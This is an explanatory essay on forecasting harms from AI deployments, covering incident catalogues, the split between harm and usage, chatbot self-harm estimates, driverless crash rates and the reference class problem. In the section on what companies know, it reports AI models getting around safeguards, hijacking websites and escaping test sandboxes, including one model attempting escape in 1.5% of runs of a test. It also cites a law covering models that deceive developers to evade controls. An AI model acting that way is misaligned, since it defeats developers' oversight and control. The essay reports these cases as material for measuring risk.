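Not all AI harms have heavy tails. Bad advice to one patient usually hurts only that patient. Heavy tails become likely when one fault can reach many people at once, which could happen with AI because millions of people use the same model. In computer security, a few extreme events already dominate the losses from data breaches and ransomware, according to *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI systems, finds that incidents per use seem to be falling while the largest losses are growing. The best-known case in 2022 was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, but companies now face wrongful death lawsuits. If both trends continue, total harm could rise even as incidents per use fall.

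Forecasters can instead estimate the chance that harm will exceed some threshold, such as 1,000 injuries. Taleb and colleagues accept that such probabilities are easier to forecast but consider them nearly useless for managing risk, because they leave out how far harm might exceed the threshold. The cyber study extrapolates from the many small losses to the size of large ones, which works only if both follow the same distribution. That is a strong assumption for AI, where a large failure may have a different cause than the small ones.

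### Forecasts that change the outcome

People who hear a forecast of harm may act to prevent it, whereas a forecast of rain has no effect on the weather. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any influential forecast would change the economy. But in 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will still come true after everyone has heard it.

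Suppose the assistant would cause 30 harms without a warning, and that the officials add enough safeguards to prevent one harm for every two in the published forecast. If they publish a forecast of 30, they prevent 15 and 15 happen. If they publish a forecast of 20, they prevent 10 and 20 happen, so the forecast is correct.

The result fails when people's response changes abruptly at a threshold. If the officials will cancel the release whenever the forecast is above 25, a forecast of 30 leads to no harms and a forecast of 25 or less leads to 30, so no published number can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) avoids this problem by giving a separate forecast for each action, which here would be 30 harms if the service releases the assistant and none if it cancels. However, only one of the two forecasts can be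 checked, so if the service cancels, nobody learns whether 30 was right.

Much of the argument over the millennium bug is about an outcome of this kind. Many older programs stored years as two digits, and experts warned that they would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent huge sums on repairs, and very little went wrong. Sceptics pointed out that South Korea and Russia had prepared little and also escaped serious trouble. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* replies that software patches went out worldwide and protected even those who had not prepared. If the repairs spread everywhere, comparing countries can't show what would have happened without them. An interviewee in the online magazine Slate said that people who succeed in avoiding a problem "then don't have the evidence" of their success. Taleb and colleagues conclude that nobody should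 judge such forecasts by their later accuracy.

The reference class also reflects warnings that people acted on. Tools that regulators stopped before release caused no harm and don't appear in the record, while the tools that do appear had whatever safeguards their makers thought necessary. If nurses checked the advice of tools A, B and C, the rate of 3 per million is the rate with nurses checking. A health service that removed the nurses because the rate looked low should expect more than 30 harms.

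## What can records of AI incidents supply?

A forecast of the chatbot's harms requires data on how many people earlier systems hurt and how often people used those systems. Road planners found the equivalent figures in government files. The closest source for AI is a handful of public incident catalogues, which volunteers and software compile mainly from the news.

### Four public catalogues

The AI Incident Database collects reports of alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system played a part. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident and which other reports belong with it. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named people. Most of these people pass on articles they happen to read.

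Incidents usually enter the database through news reports. In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an AI scribe, software that writes up medical appointments, had added a false claim of drug use to a patient's record. About a month later, the story was added as incident 1695. But incident 1690, about a Kansas police lieutenant who used licence-plate readers to watch his estranged wife, comes from a 2022 article, so a jump in new entries can consist partly of old events.

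The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) relies on software instead. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the system pulls AI-related events from a news service called Event Registry. A language model then reads a summary of each event and labels it an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly have led to harm) or unrelated. The system groups articles within a four-day window, so one lawsuit that makes the news in March and again in June may become two incidents. The software also labels some general stories as incidents. For example, the July 2026 entry *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* describes a trend, with no particular victim or date.

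The third catalogue, AIAAIC (short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), takes submissions from the public, which human reviewers check. MIT's tracker sorts entries from the AI Incident Database and adds no cases of its own. According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, its tool calls Anthropic's language model Claude twice for each incident, first to summarise and classify it and then to rate how severe the harm was.

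| Catalogue | Where cases come from | Who classifies them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, mostly news articles | Human editors | 1,597 incidents (July 2026) |
| OECD monitor | Event Registry news feed | Language model | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (spring 2026) |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions | Human reviewers | Probably over 1,000 that the AI Incident Database lacks |
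| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database | Claude | 1,498 incidents |

The AIAAIC figure is an inference from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which merged the first three catalogues into 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The two hand-reviewed catalogues together supplied 2,872 of these, and the OECD's monitor supplied the other 6,129. The monitor had listed 9,218 incidents months earlier, so removing duplicates and events without harm cut about a third of its entries.

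### Three things in one count

The number of incidents in a catalogue depends on how much people use AI, how often a use causes harm, and what share of the harms reaches the catalogue. If a catalogue lists 20 injuries from medical chatbots one year and 60 the next, patients may have used chatbots three times as much, the chatbots may have become three times as dangerous, or journalists may have started reporting three times the share of injuries after a famous lawsuit. Each explanation fits the same counts, but only an increase in how dangerous the chatbots are should change the harm rate in a forecast.

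The OECD's *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* found that reported incidents are increasing but remain a stable share of all AI-related events in the news. Much of the increase may therefore be growth in news about AI. A forecaster needs the rate of harm per use, which the share of news events doesn't measure. If use of AI has grown faster than news about it, harm per use may well have fallen.

Probably only a small share of AI harms reaches an incident catalogue. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters: somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI contributed, record it and report it, and then the catalogue's editors must find the report and judge it in scope. If 60% of cases passed each filter, fewer than 5% would pass all six (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). The share also varies widely by type of harm. A shocking chatbot reply in English is likely to be included. A credit-scoring program that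 penalises certain postcodes in a country without English-language media probably won't be, because no single victim can afford to pursue it.

Reporters' interests change, which can distort trends in incident records, whereas missing the same fraction of incidents each year would have little effect. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that attention to some grows, while attention to others fluctuates or declines.

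Catalogues are more useful for learning what kinds of harm occur and how. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, went through 499 incidents by hand and found that most of them hurt people other than the user. This might lead an official who had been thinking only of patients to ask who else a chatbot could harm. The severity codes need to be read with care, though, because Li and colleagues assumed the worst where a report did not give the outcome. In one incident a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they coded the decision as a mistake without knowing whether it was.

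### A method for separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues borrow from epidemiologists, who also have to study harms using incomplete reports and without knowing the population's size. Their method compares two periods, usually consecutive years.

The analyst first writes a question in a fixed form called SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe: among certain subjects with a certain opportunity for harm, how many risk events happen in a given time? To fit "Are chatbots getting more dangerous?" into this form, the analyst has to decide which users, which conversations and which outcome to count.

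Next comes an estimate of total harm and a separate estimate of exposure, for both periods. Each estimate gets a tier according to its evidence:

1. An authoritative source, such as crash reports to a regulator, gives the figure directly.
2. The analyst combines partial sources, and uses incident catalogues as a floor for harm.
3. Experts give a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the experts cannot agree or their range covers more than a factor of 100.

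Dividing the growth in harm by the growth in exposure gives the trend in harm per use, and the two trends together give one of four trajectories. Confidence in the result can be no higher than confidence in the weaker of the two growth estimates.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

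Finally, the analyst states how uncertain each of the four estimates is. An uncertainty factor of two means the analyst is 95% sure that the true value lies between half and double the estimate. A computer repeatedly draws random values from these ranges and records how often each trajectory occurs. A draw counts as "unclassifiable" if either trend is within about 5% of flat.

The analyst picks the uncertainty factors by judgment, and the method does not account for how bad the harms are in total. A trajectory can be labelled "mitigating" even when harm is large and growing.

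### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is the estimate of bad chatbot replies about suicide and self-harm, 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They first used a language model to search the AI Incident Database. It found two matching entries for 2024, each about one suicide. For 2025 it found 12 entries and estimated that they contained between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

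Only six of the 12 entries concern individual people. Three describe safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give bad replies. The other three each cover many cases, and two of them account for almost the entire count. One is based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

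The OECD's monitor gave eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed composites and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. So the catalogues could support a several-thousandfold, tenfold or threefold rise, depending on who cleaned them and how.

Mengesha and colleagues treat catalogue counts as a hard floor, reasoning that true harm cannot be lower than recorded harm. The composites weaken that reasoning, because a user who shows signs of suicidal thinking has not necessarily received a bad reply. This problem makes no difference here, since even 110,025 is far below 4 million, but it would if the floor and the estimate were close.

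Mengesha and colleagues combined published figures for their main estimate. They calculated that weekly American users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to every chatbot gave three times as many such conversations in 2025 as in 2024. They also used OpenAI's published figures on how often its models replied badly, from which they took rates of about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

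Bad replies grew by a factor of 1.7 while conversations tripled, so harm per conversation fell to a little under 0.6 of its earlier level. The method classes this as "mitigating", with a weight of 59%, against 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

### Does the conclusion hold?

The fall in harm per conversation is the more reliable half. It depends on OpenAI's grading of its own models on conversations it described as challenging. Ordinary conversations probably go better, so the estimate of millions of bad replies is likely too high, but the improvement between models could still be about right. Other companies may not have improved as much as OpenAI. If about a third of the 2025 conversations took place on other chatbots, and those chatbots' rate of bad replies stayed at 60%, the overall rate would still have dropped from 60% to roughly 43%.

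The 59% also understates the evidence that harm per conversation fell. The uncertainty factors that Mengesha and colleagues chose give about an 82% chance that it fell by more than 5%, but they then move some of that probability to "unclassifiable" whenever the direction of a trend is in doubt. Their simulation also treats the errors in harm and exposure as independent, although they calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad replies. An error in the number of users would therefore shift both estimates in the same direction and mostly cancel out in harm per conversation.

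The claim that total harm rose is weaker. It depends on the 0.15% share, which OpenAI measured only in late 2025, also applying to 2024. If the share was 0.25% in 2024, when fewer people used chatbots, both years had about 4 million bad replies.

The yearly totals also obscure a late drop in bad replies. If the number of users grew steadily, the same inputs imply that bad replies rose from about 130,000 in January 2024 to about 650,000 in July 2025, then fell back to about 130,000 in December, when there were seven times as many users as at the start. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period. A forecast of harm for 2026 should start from December's 8%, because the 2025 average of 33% comes mostly from models that OpenAI had already replaced.

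This case worked because one company published unusually specific figures. Mengesha and colleagues abstained on three of their five questions: cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and investment scams that use deepfakes. For wrongful arrests, they had a handful of documented cases a year and a count of about 60,000 federal face searches over several years, but nobody has counted the searches by state and local police, who do most of them. For scams, the FBI's complaint centre received about 4,400 investment fraud complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, but older surveys suggest that only about 5% of fraud victims complain to an official body or a consumer bureau.

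### What companies know

Companies hold many of the missing figures. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included getting around safeguards, hijacking websites and escaping from sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test models. The article relies on unnamed sources, who said many of the incidents had not become public.

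A forecaster could not simply add these to the 9,001 known incidents. They include both failed and successful attempts, and some happened in tests where the companies were trying to make the model misbehave. Most are not known to have hurt anyone. Developers also run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a small failure rate produces thousands of incidents. Mills gives one rate, from Anthropic's published report on its model Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not complete any other way. A rate from such a test is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it has a denominator, unlike almost everything in the public catalogues.

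Companies' own logs are also incomplete. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents.

Listed companies must tell American investors about important risks, so their filings might fill some of the gap. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested this with 307 entries from the AI Incident Database that they matched to 21 listed companies. They read the companies' filings from the 12 months after each incident. The filings named only four incidents and mentioned three more through a legal consequence such as a lawsuit. In 278 cases the filings contained general language about AI risk.

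The few substantive disclosures mostly involved large sums or formal legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its driverless-car business. Chincholikar and Chawla do not accuse the other companies of breaking the law, because the rules require them to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important. Four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) account for more than three quarters of the sample, but leaving out the biggest two or five companies barely changes the result.

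Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies' filings before and after 1,901 incidents mentioned the relevant type of risk. For half of the incidents, the filings did not mention it either time. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. A reference class built from filings would include a fair list of the ways AI can cost its owner money but omit most of the harm to everyone else.

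### What the law requires

New laws oblige some companies to report incidents to governments. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report "serious incidents" to national authorities. These are incidents that directly or indirectly cause any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
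- serious harm to property or the environment

The reporting deadline is two days for incidents that disrupt critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. A separate article requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

California's SB 53 applies only to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the term covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. It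 also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same definition. An earlier version would have applied only above a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

If the symptom chatbot told a patient having a heart attack to rest at home and the patient died, the EU's definition could cover the death, provided the chatbot counted as a high-risk system. The American laws would almost certainly not apply, because bad medical advice is neither loss of control nor a catastrophe. Those laws probably wouldn't cover most of the episodes Mills describes either.

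None of these laws requires authorities to publish the reports, and the EU's national authorities need not combine theirs, so researchers may never see them. Even a complete public record would show the number of harms but not the number of uses, unless regulators collected that too.

### Driverless cars

Automated driving is the best-measured exception. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. These include any crash that sent someone to hospital or opened an airbag, if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies also publicise how far their cars have driven. Mengesha and colleagues used the crash reports and these distances to estimate crash rates for vehicles that can drive themselves without constant human supervision.

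| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes with injury or property damage | 537 | 1,021 |
| Estimated miles driven | 57 million | 187 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 |

Crashes nearly doubled, but miles driven more than tripled, so crashes per mile fell by about 40%. Most of the crashes caused property damage but no injuries. The regulator warns that early reports can be wrong and that two companies may report the same crash.

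The mileage is the weaker figure. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, announced 100 million total miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the mileage for all companies from these milestones by assuming that Waymo drives about 58% of automated miles, the midpoint between its 49% share of miles in an industry report and its 68% share of reported crashes. Using 49% instead would lower the 2025 rate to about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and using 68% would raise it to about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the improvement doesn't depend on which share is used.

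The crash reports also allow a rough check on how much the news-based catalogues miss. Chincholikar and Chawla matched 17 entries in the AI Incident Database to Waymo, covering more than seven years. If Waymo's 68% share held in both 2024 and 2025, the regulator received about 1,000 reports on its cars in those two years alone. Editors have good reason to leave out minor crashes, and other drivers caused some of the crashes reported. But on this estimate, fewer than one in 50 reached the catalogue, even though journalists follow self-driving cars closely.

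Multiplying the rate per mile by the expected mileage gives a forecast. A city that expects ten million driverless miles next year would forecast 54 reported crashes at the 2025 rate and 94 at the 2024 rate. Pooling the two years, as in the example of the three symptom checkers, gives 64. This forecast is probably too high, because the cars were less safe when the older crashes happened.

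## How should the reference class be chosen?

This year's driverless cars are the obvious reference class for next year's, but the health service's symptom-checking assistant has no obvious match. It does the job of earlier symptom checkers, serves the kind of patients who phone nurse lines, runs on the same technology as general chatbots, and may legally count as a new medical device. Each of these classes has its own base rate, so the officials' forecast depends heavily on which one they pick.

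### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn pointed out in 1876 that any person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. His example was whether John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis), would live to sixty-one. That would look likely from records of fifty-year-old Englishmen but not from records of people with consumption.

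The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this the problem of the reference class. In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), he proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For John Smith, that would be fifty-year-old Englishmen with consumption, if there were enough data on them. Reichenbach saw that this rule does not always give an answer. A forecaster may have good statistics for two classes but almost none for the cases that belong to both, and the two known rates do not determine the rate in the overlap. The officials face this problem because their assistant is both a symptom checker and a chatbot built on a language model, and few tools with long records are both.

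American courts faced this problem after officers arrested Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian heroin smuggler, at New York's JFK airport in 1991. His sentence depended partly on how much heroin he had carried on seven earlier trips without being caught. Prosecutors offered an estimate based on Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between his first trip and his last. They could instead have used smugglers of all nationalities, or smugglers on the same route. Five rulings addressed the question, and legal scholars have argued ever since about whether the prosecutors chose the right class.

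In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the reference class problem affects every account of probability. It most plainly affects frequentists, who define an event's probability as how often events of that kind occur, and so must say which events are of that kind. Other philosophers hold that a probability is a degree of belief. If they ask only that a person's beliefs be consistent, the officials may believe in any harm rate they like. If they also ask that beliefs follow recorded frequencies, they have to say which frequencies. Hájek's solution is to treat every probability as conditional. On this view the assistant has one harm rate given that it is a symptom checker and another given that it is a chatbot, but no unconditional rate.

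*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) also concludes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", since different ways of describing a case can reasonably lead to different predictions. But the officials still have to choose one number for their forecast, and neither argument is enough to determine it.

Statistics can help choose a reference class when a forecaster makes thousands of predictions at once, such as the readmission risk of every patient in a hospital, because the predictions can be checked against many outcomes. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem in that setting but cannot solve it for an individual case. A new AI deployment is an individual case, so on this view statistics alone cannot settle which reference class to use for it.

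### Narrow classes and wide ones

A narrow class resembles the new case closely but usually has few members. A wide class has many members that resemble it less.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant's true harm rate is 2 per million uses. The officials can use a narrow class, whose true rate differs from the assistant's by about 0.5 per million, or a wide class, whose rate differs by about 1.5. The wide class has so many recorded uses that luck hardly affects its rate, so its typical error is about 1.5. The narrow class is also subject to luck, and its typical error is

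√(difference² + luck²).

If the narrow class has 2 million recorded uses, it should contain about four harms, give or take two, so chance adds an error of about 1 per million. The total error is √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.1 per million, and the narrow class is better. With only 500,000 uses, chance adds an error of about 2 per million, the total is about 2.1, and the wide class is better. The two classes are equally good at about a million uses. The officials can't do this calculation in practice because they don't know how far either class differs from their assistant.

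Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, asked 76 managers in Belgium and Italy which properties make two projects similar. They then sorted 52 finished projects into classes by the best six properties and measured how much the classes improved on the original forecasts.

| Number of matching properties | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
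| Improvement in time forecasts (percentage points) | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Improvement in cost forecasts (percentage points) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

Accuracy improved as projects were matched on more properties, up to five, and then fell by an amount small enough to be chance. If each property had only two levels, five properties would make 32 classes, with fewer than two projects in each on average. *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations* (2021), the fuller version of the study, warns that matching on more properties shrinks the classes and makes the results less reliable.

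Legal scholars have looked for a formula for choosing the class. In 2009 Edward Cheng proposed using Akaike's information criterion, which scores a model better the more closely it fits past data and worse for every extra parameter. James Franklin argued that the ideal class contains all the cases that share every relevant feature with the new one. He counted a feature as relevant if the outcome varies with it, as the price of a house varies with the number of bathrooms but not with the owner's eye colour. Both proposals need plenty of data. With three earlier symptom checkers, nobody could tell whether the harm rate varies with the type of software, the age of the patients or neither.

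### Four classes for one assistant

The four candidate classes for the assistant have published evidence of very different kinds, and most of it concerns wrong advice, not injury.

- **Earlier symptom checkers.** Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, ran 45 written cases through 23 symptom checkers. For emergencies, the checkers recommended emergency care 80% of the time.
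- **Telephone triage.** Huibers, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care*, reviewed studies of lines staffed mostly by nurses. The advice was safe for 89% of real patients with urgent problems. In studies where researchers had simulated patients call with high-risk complaints, it was safe only 46% of the time.
- **General chatbots.** Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked what they would do. Of those who consulted a chatbot, fewer than 44.2% chose the right level of care.
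- **New medical devices.** The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of injuries from devices, but warns that the reports alone cannot establish how often injuries happen. They have the same missing denominator as the AI incident catalogues.

Turning these figures into harms takes two invented assumptions: one use in 100 is an emergency, and 15 in every 10,000 missed emergencies end in serious harm. The second is set so that the symptom-checker class gives 30 harms in 10 million uses, the same forecast as the three invented tools did earlier. The formula is then

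expected harms = 10,000,000 × 0.01 × share missed × 0.0015 = 150 × share missed.

| Reference class | Share of emergencies missed | Expected serious harms |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom checkers | 20% | 30 |
| Telephone triage, real patients | 11% | 17 |
| Telephone triage, simulated patients | 54% | 81 |
| General chatbots | 56% | 84 |
| New medical devices | None published; invented rate of 0.5 harms per million uses | 5 |

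The forecast ranges from 5 to 84, a factor of about 17, for the same assistant and the same number of patients. The two rows for telephone triage differ by a factor of five, so how researchers measured a class can matter as much as the choice of class. Simulated callers present the hardest cases, which are rare among real callers.

The figure for general chatbots is probably too high, because the table counts some decisions to go to hospital unnecessarily as missed emergencies, and newer models have replaced the ones in the study. People in the study who used no chatbot did no worse than those who did. If the officials want to know how much harm the assistant will add, compared with leaving patients to decide as they do now, this result suggests a number close to zero.

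Cost forecasters face a similar spread. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a comparison of 25 project types in which average overruns ranged from 1% to 238%. But cost forecasters can easily tell whether a project is a bridge, whereas people can disagree in good faith about whether the assistant is a chatbot or a medical device.

### Reference class tennis

People can also disagree in bad faith. The assistant's maker could argue for medical devices as the reference class and forecast 5 harms, while a patients' group could argue for general chatbots and forecast 84, and both would be following the method.

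In a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called arguments in which each side picks its own reference class "reference class tennis". His example was the effect of an AI that could improve itself. One forum member, taw, had compared the idea to beliefs that a new world is coming, which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson had compared it to the few times when growth suddenly sped up. In Hanson's figures, the human population doubled every 230,000 years under hunting and every 860 years under farming, and the economy now doubles about every 15 years. He extrapolated that it would double every week or two in a new era. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to choose a class, it would contain only two past events, the origin of life and the beginning of design by humans. He argued that whatever happened,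 someone could say afterwards that it had been similar to their class and dissimilar to the others.

Yudkowsky accepts the outside view where experiments support it, as with students' predictions of when they will finish an essay. A student who planned to finish the last three essays about ten days early, but finished each a day or two before the deadline, will probably finish the next one a day or two before the deadline too. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from the same barrel, because the new case differs from the past ones no more than they differ from each other. When the new case differs more than that, he prefers to reason about causes and accept vague predictions.

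Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length. He saw inside and outside views as a continuum. Outside views rely on surface features whose value is widely known, while inside views rely on hidden features and longer chains of inference, so people who use them need to show that those features are well grounded. In an earlier mailing-list exchange, in 2005, Yudkowsky had said that no past situation was similar enough to AI for an outside view. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, suggested taking events that someone had predicted while insisting that nothing like them had ever happened, and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky answered that if no class is immediately obvious, nobody can make one up and call it an outside view.

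Hanson's class is clever, and it would be useful against a forecaster who claims a case is unique. But unless he added more features, it would give a cure for ageing and a perpetual motion machine the same probability, and choosing those features would reopen the argument over how to choose the class.

Yudkowsky's test is too strict if taken literally, because no future case is a random draw from the past. Even a person predicting this year's Christmas shopping has to decide how many earlier years count. Forecasters have also done well with loose classes. In the 1890s people worried that coal was running out, and someone who ignored the details and assumed growth would continue as in other decades would have been right. The test works better as a matter of degree. Nurse lines differ in their scripts and staffing, but none produces its advice with a language model, so the assistant differs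 more from all of them than they do from each other.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, would call that comparison an analogy. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) he defines analogy as a reference class with lower standards, where the sample can be small and the similarities weak. He complains that people now use "outside view" for trend extrapolation, deference to experts and even the feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class, yet all of them benefit from the good reputation that reference classes gained from experiments. He advises dropping the term and naming the actual method.

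A later reviewer on the forum thought this was far too absolute, because misuse of a word is a poor reason to ban it, and recommended asking people what they mean. The two positions have much the same implication for the officials, who can learn little from a forecast of 17 harms "on the outside view" until they know that it came from nurses and real patients.

The same disagreement occurs in the wider debate about AI. Kokotajlo's example is whether to think of AI as a technology or as a new intelligent species. People who want new international bodies for AI have used CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the UN's climate panel as models. Such comparisons can help forecasters decide what to look for, but each includes only one or two cases, which is too few for a base rate. For events with no precedent, such as human extinction, people disagree even about which analogy to use.

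### Setting the criteria first

A forecaster who writes down what makes a case similar before looking at any harm rates cannot choose a class because it gives the answer they want. *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define “Similar”* (2026) describes how this might work with American mass transit projects. Planners usually group these by official labels such as "light rail" or "metro". The study used a clustering algorithm to regroup them by track length, number of stations, share of track underground and type of train, without data on costs or delays. The new groups had different distributions of overruns, so they needed different uplifts to their estimates. The study advises forecasters to define and justify their criteria, try other groupings and disclose how much the result changes.

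This is good evidence that grouping matters, but it doesn't show that criteria chosen in advance produce more accurate forecasts. Writing criteria down also doesn't make the forecaster impartial, because anyone who works in digital health already knows roughly which tools have the worst reputation and can write criteria that exclude them. Kahneman's condition for using the method under political pressure is that an independent body checks the numbers. Such a body would help here too if it also set the criteria.

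The officials could use the SORT question of Mengesha and colleagues, because a past incident is a full match only if it fits all four components. They might specify adults with new symptoms, a conversation with an automated advice tool, serious harm after advice to wait, and one year. Harm after a chatbot's advice would then be a full match, and harm after a nurse's advice would be a partial one because the adviser was a person. The officials could count the two separately.

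### Matching the mechanism of harm

Another remedy is to compare cases by how the harm comes about instead of by the kind of product. Yudkowsky argues for this in *The Outside View’s Domain*, an imaginary dialogue with Plato. One speaker objects that Kahneman generalised over things nearly as alike as flips of one coin, while Plato generalises across processes with different internal mechanisms.

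The assistant could hurt people in several ways, and each points to a different class:

| How the harm happens | Where similar cases are |
|---|---|
| The assistant tells a patient with an emergency to wait | Symptom checkers and nurse lines |
| It agrees with a distressed patient's harmful plans over a long conversation | General chatbots |
| A faulty update gives thousands of patients wrong advice at once | Software in medical devices |

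The officials would then forecast each kind of harm from its own class and, if the harms are comparable, add up the results. This would settle much of the dispute between the maker and the patients' group, because each side's class suits some of the harms.

The closest test of this idea comes from accounting. *Forecasting earnings using k nearest neighbors* describes two earlier studies of how to choose comparison firms when forecasting a company's profits. Forecasts became less accurate when the comparison was restricted to firms in the same industry, but more accurate when it was restricted to firms at the same stage of their life cycle. This is presumably because a start-up's profits behave more like another start-up's than like those of an old firm in the same industry. An obvious category such as industry can therefore be the wrong basis for a reference class. The evidence is indirect,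 since the studies forecast profits rather than harms, and life-cycle stage is only a rough proxy for a mechanism.

Hanson's point about hidden features applies to choosing a reference class by mechanism. Someone has to identify the mechanisms by inside-view reasoning, which may miss the one that causes the harm. The method also fails for a mechanism that no past case shares.

### Weighting cases by similarity

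Moontower Meta's *Michael Mauboussin Guide to Making Better Comparisons*, a summary of an investment strategist's advice, describes "similarity-based" forecasting, in which the forecaster starts with a wide sample, scores how similar each case is to the new one, and gives the most similar cases the most weight. With this method, the officials don't have to declare each past case in or out.

For harm rates, this can mean counting each past use as a fraction of a use:

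harm rate = Σ (weight × harms) / Σ (weight × uses).

The three invented tools from earlier had 1 harm in 1 million uses (A), 2 in 1 million (B) and 9 in 2 million (C). Suppose C runs on a language model, as the new assistant does, so the officials give C a weight of 1, B 0.3 and A 0.2. That makes 9.8 weighted harms in 2.5 million weighted uses, or 3.9 per million, and raises the forecast from 30 harms to 39. The maker might argue that A is the closest match, because nurses check its advice and will check the assistant's too. Weights of 1 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C give a forecast of 20 harms.

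If each side had chosen a single tool, their forecasts would have been 10 and 45, a difference of a factor of 4.5. Weighting reduces this to a factor of 2, and the two sides can now argue about whether nurses matter more than the type of software.

In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) found that the approach forecast film revenues better than regression models did. In a separate study of private-equity investments, a reference class did better than a few analogies that the decision maker already knew. McKinsey's *Taking the “outside view”* describes a group at a private-equity firm that forecast a median return of about 50% on one of its investments, then found that this was more than double the return on the most similar deals. The head of a film studio also told McKinsey that he typically used only one comparable film to forecast revenue.

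Weighting past cases by similarity is relatively easy for film because studios release hundreds of films a year and their earnings are public. AI harm has far fewer cases and no agreed way to score similarity, so the weights would be largely guesswork. McKinsey's claim that the correct reference class can cut estimation errors by 70% is of limited use to officials who don't know which class is correct.

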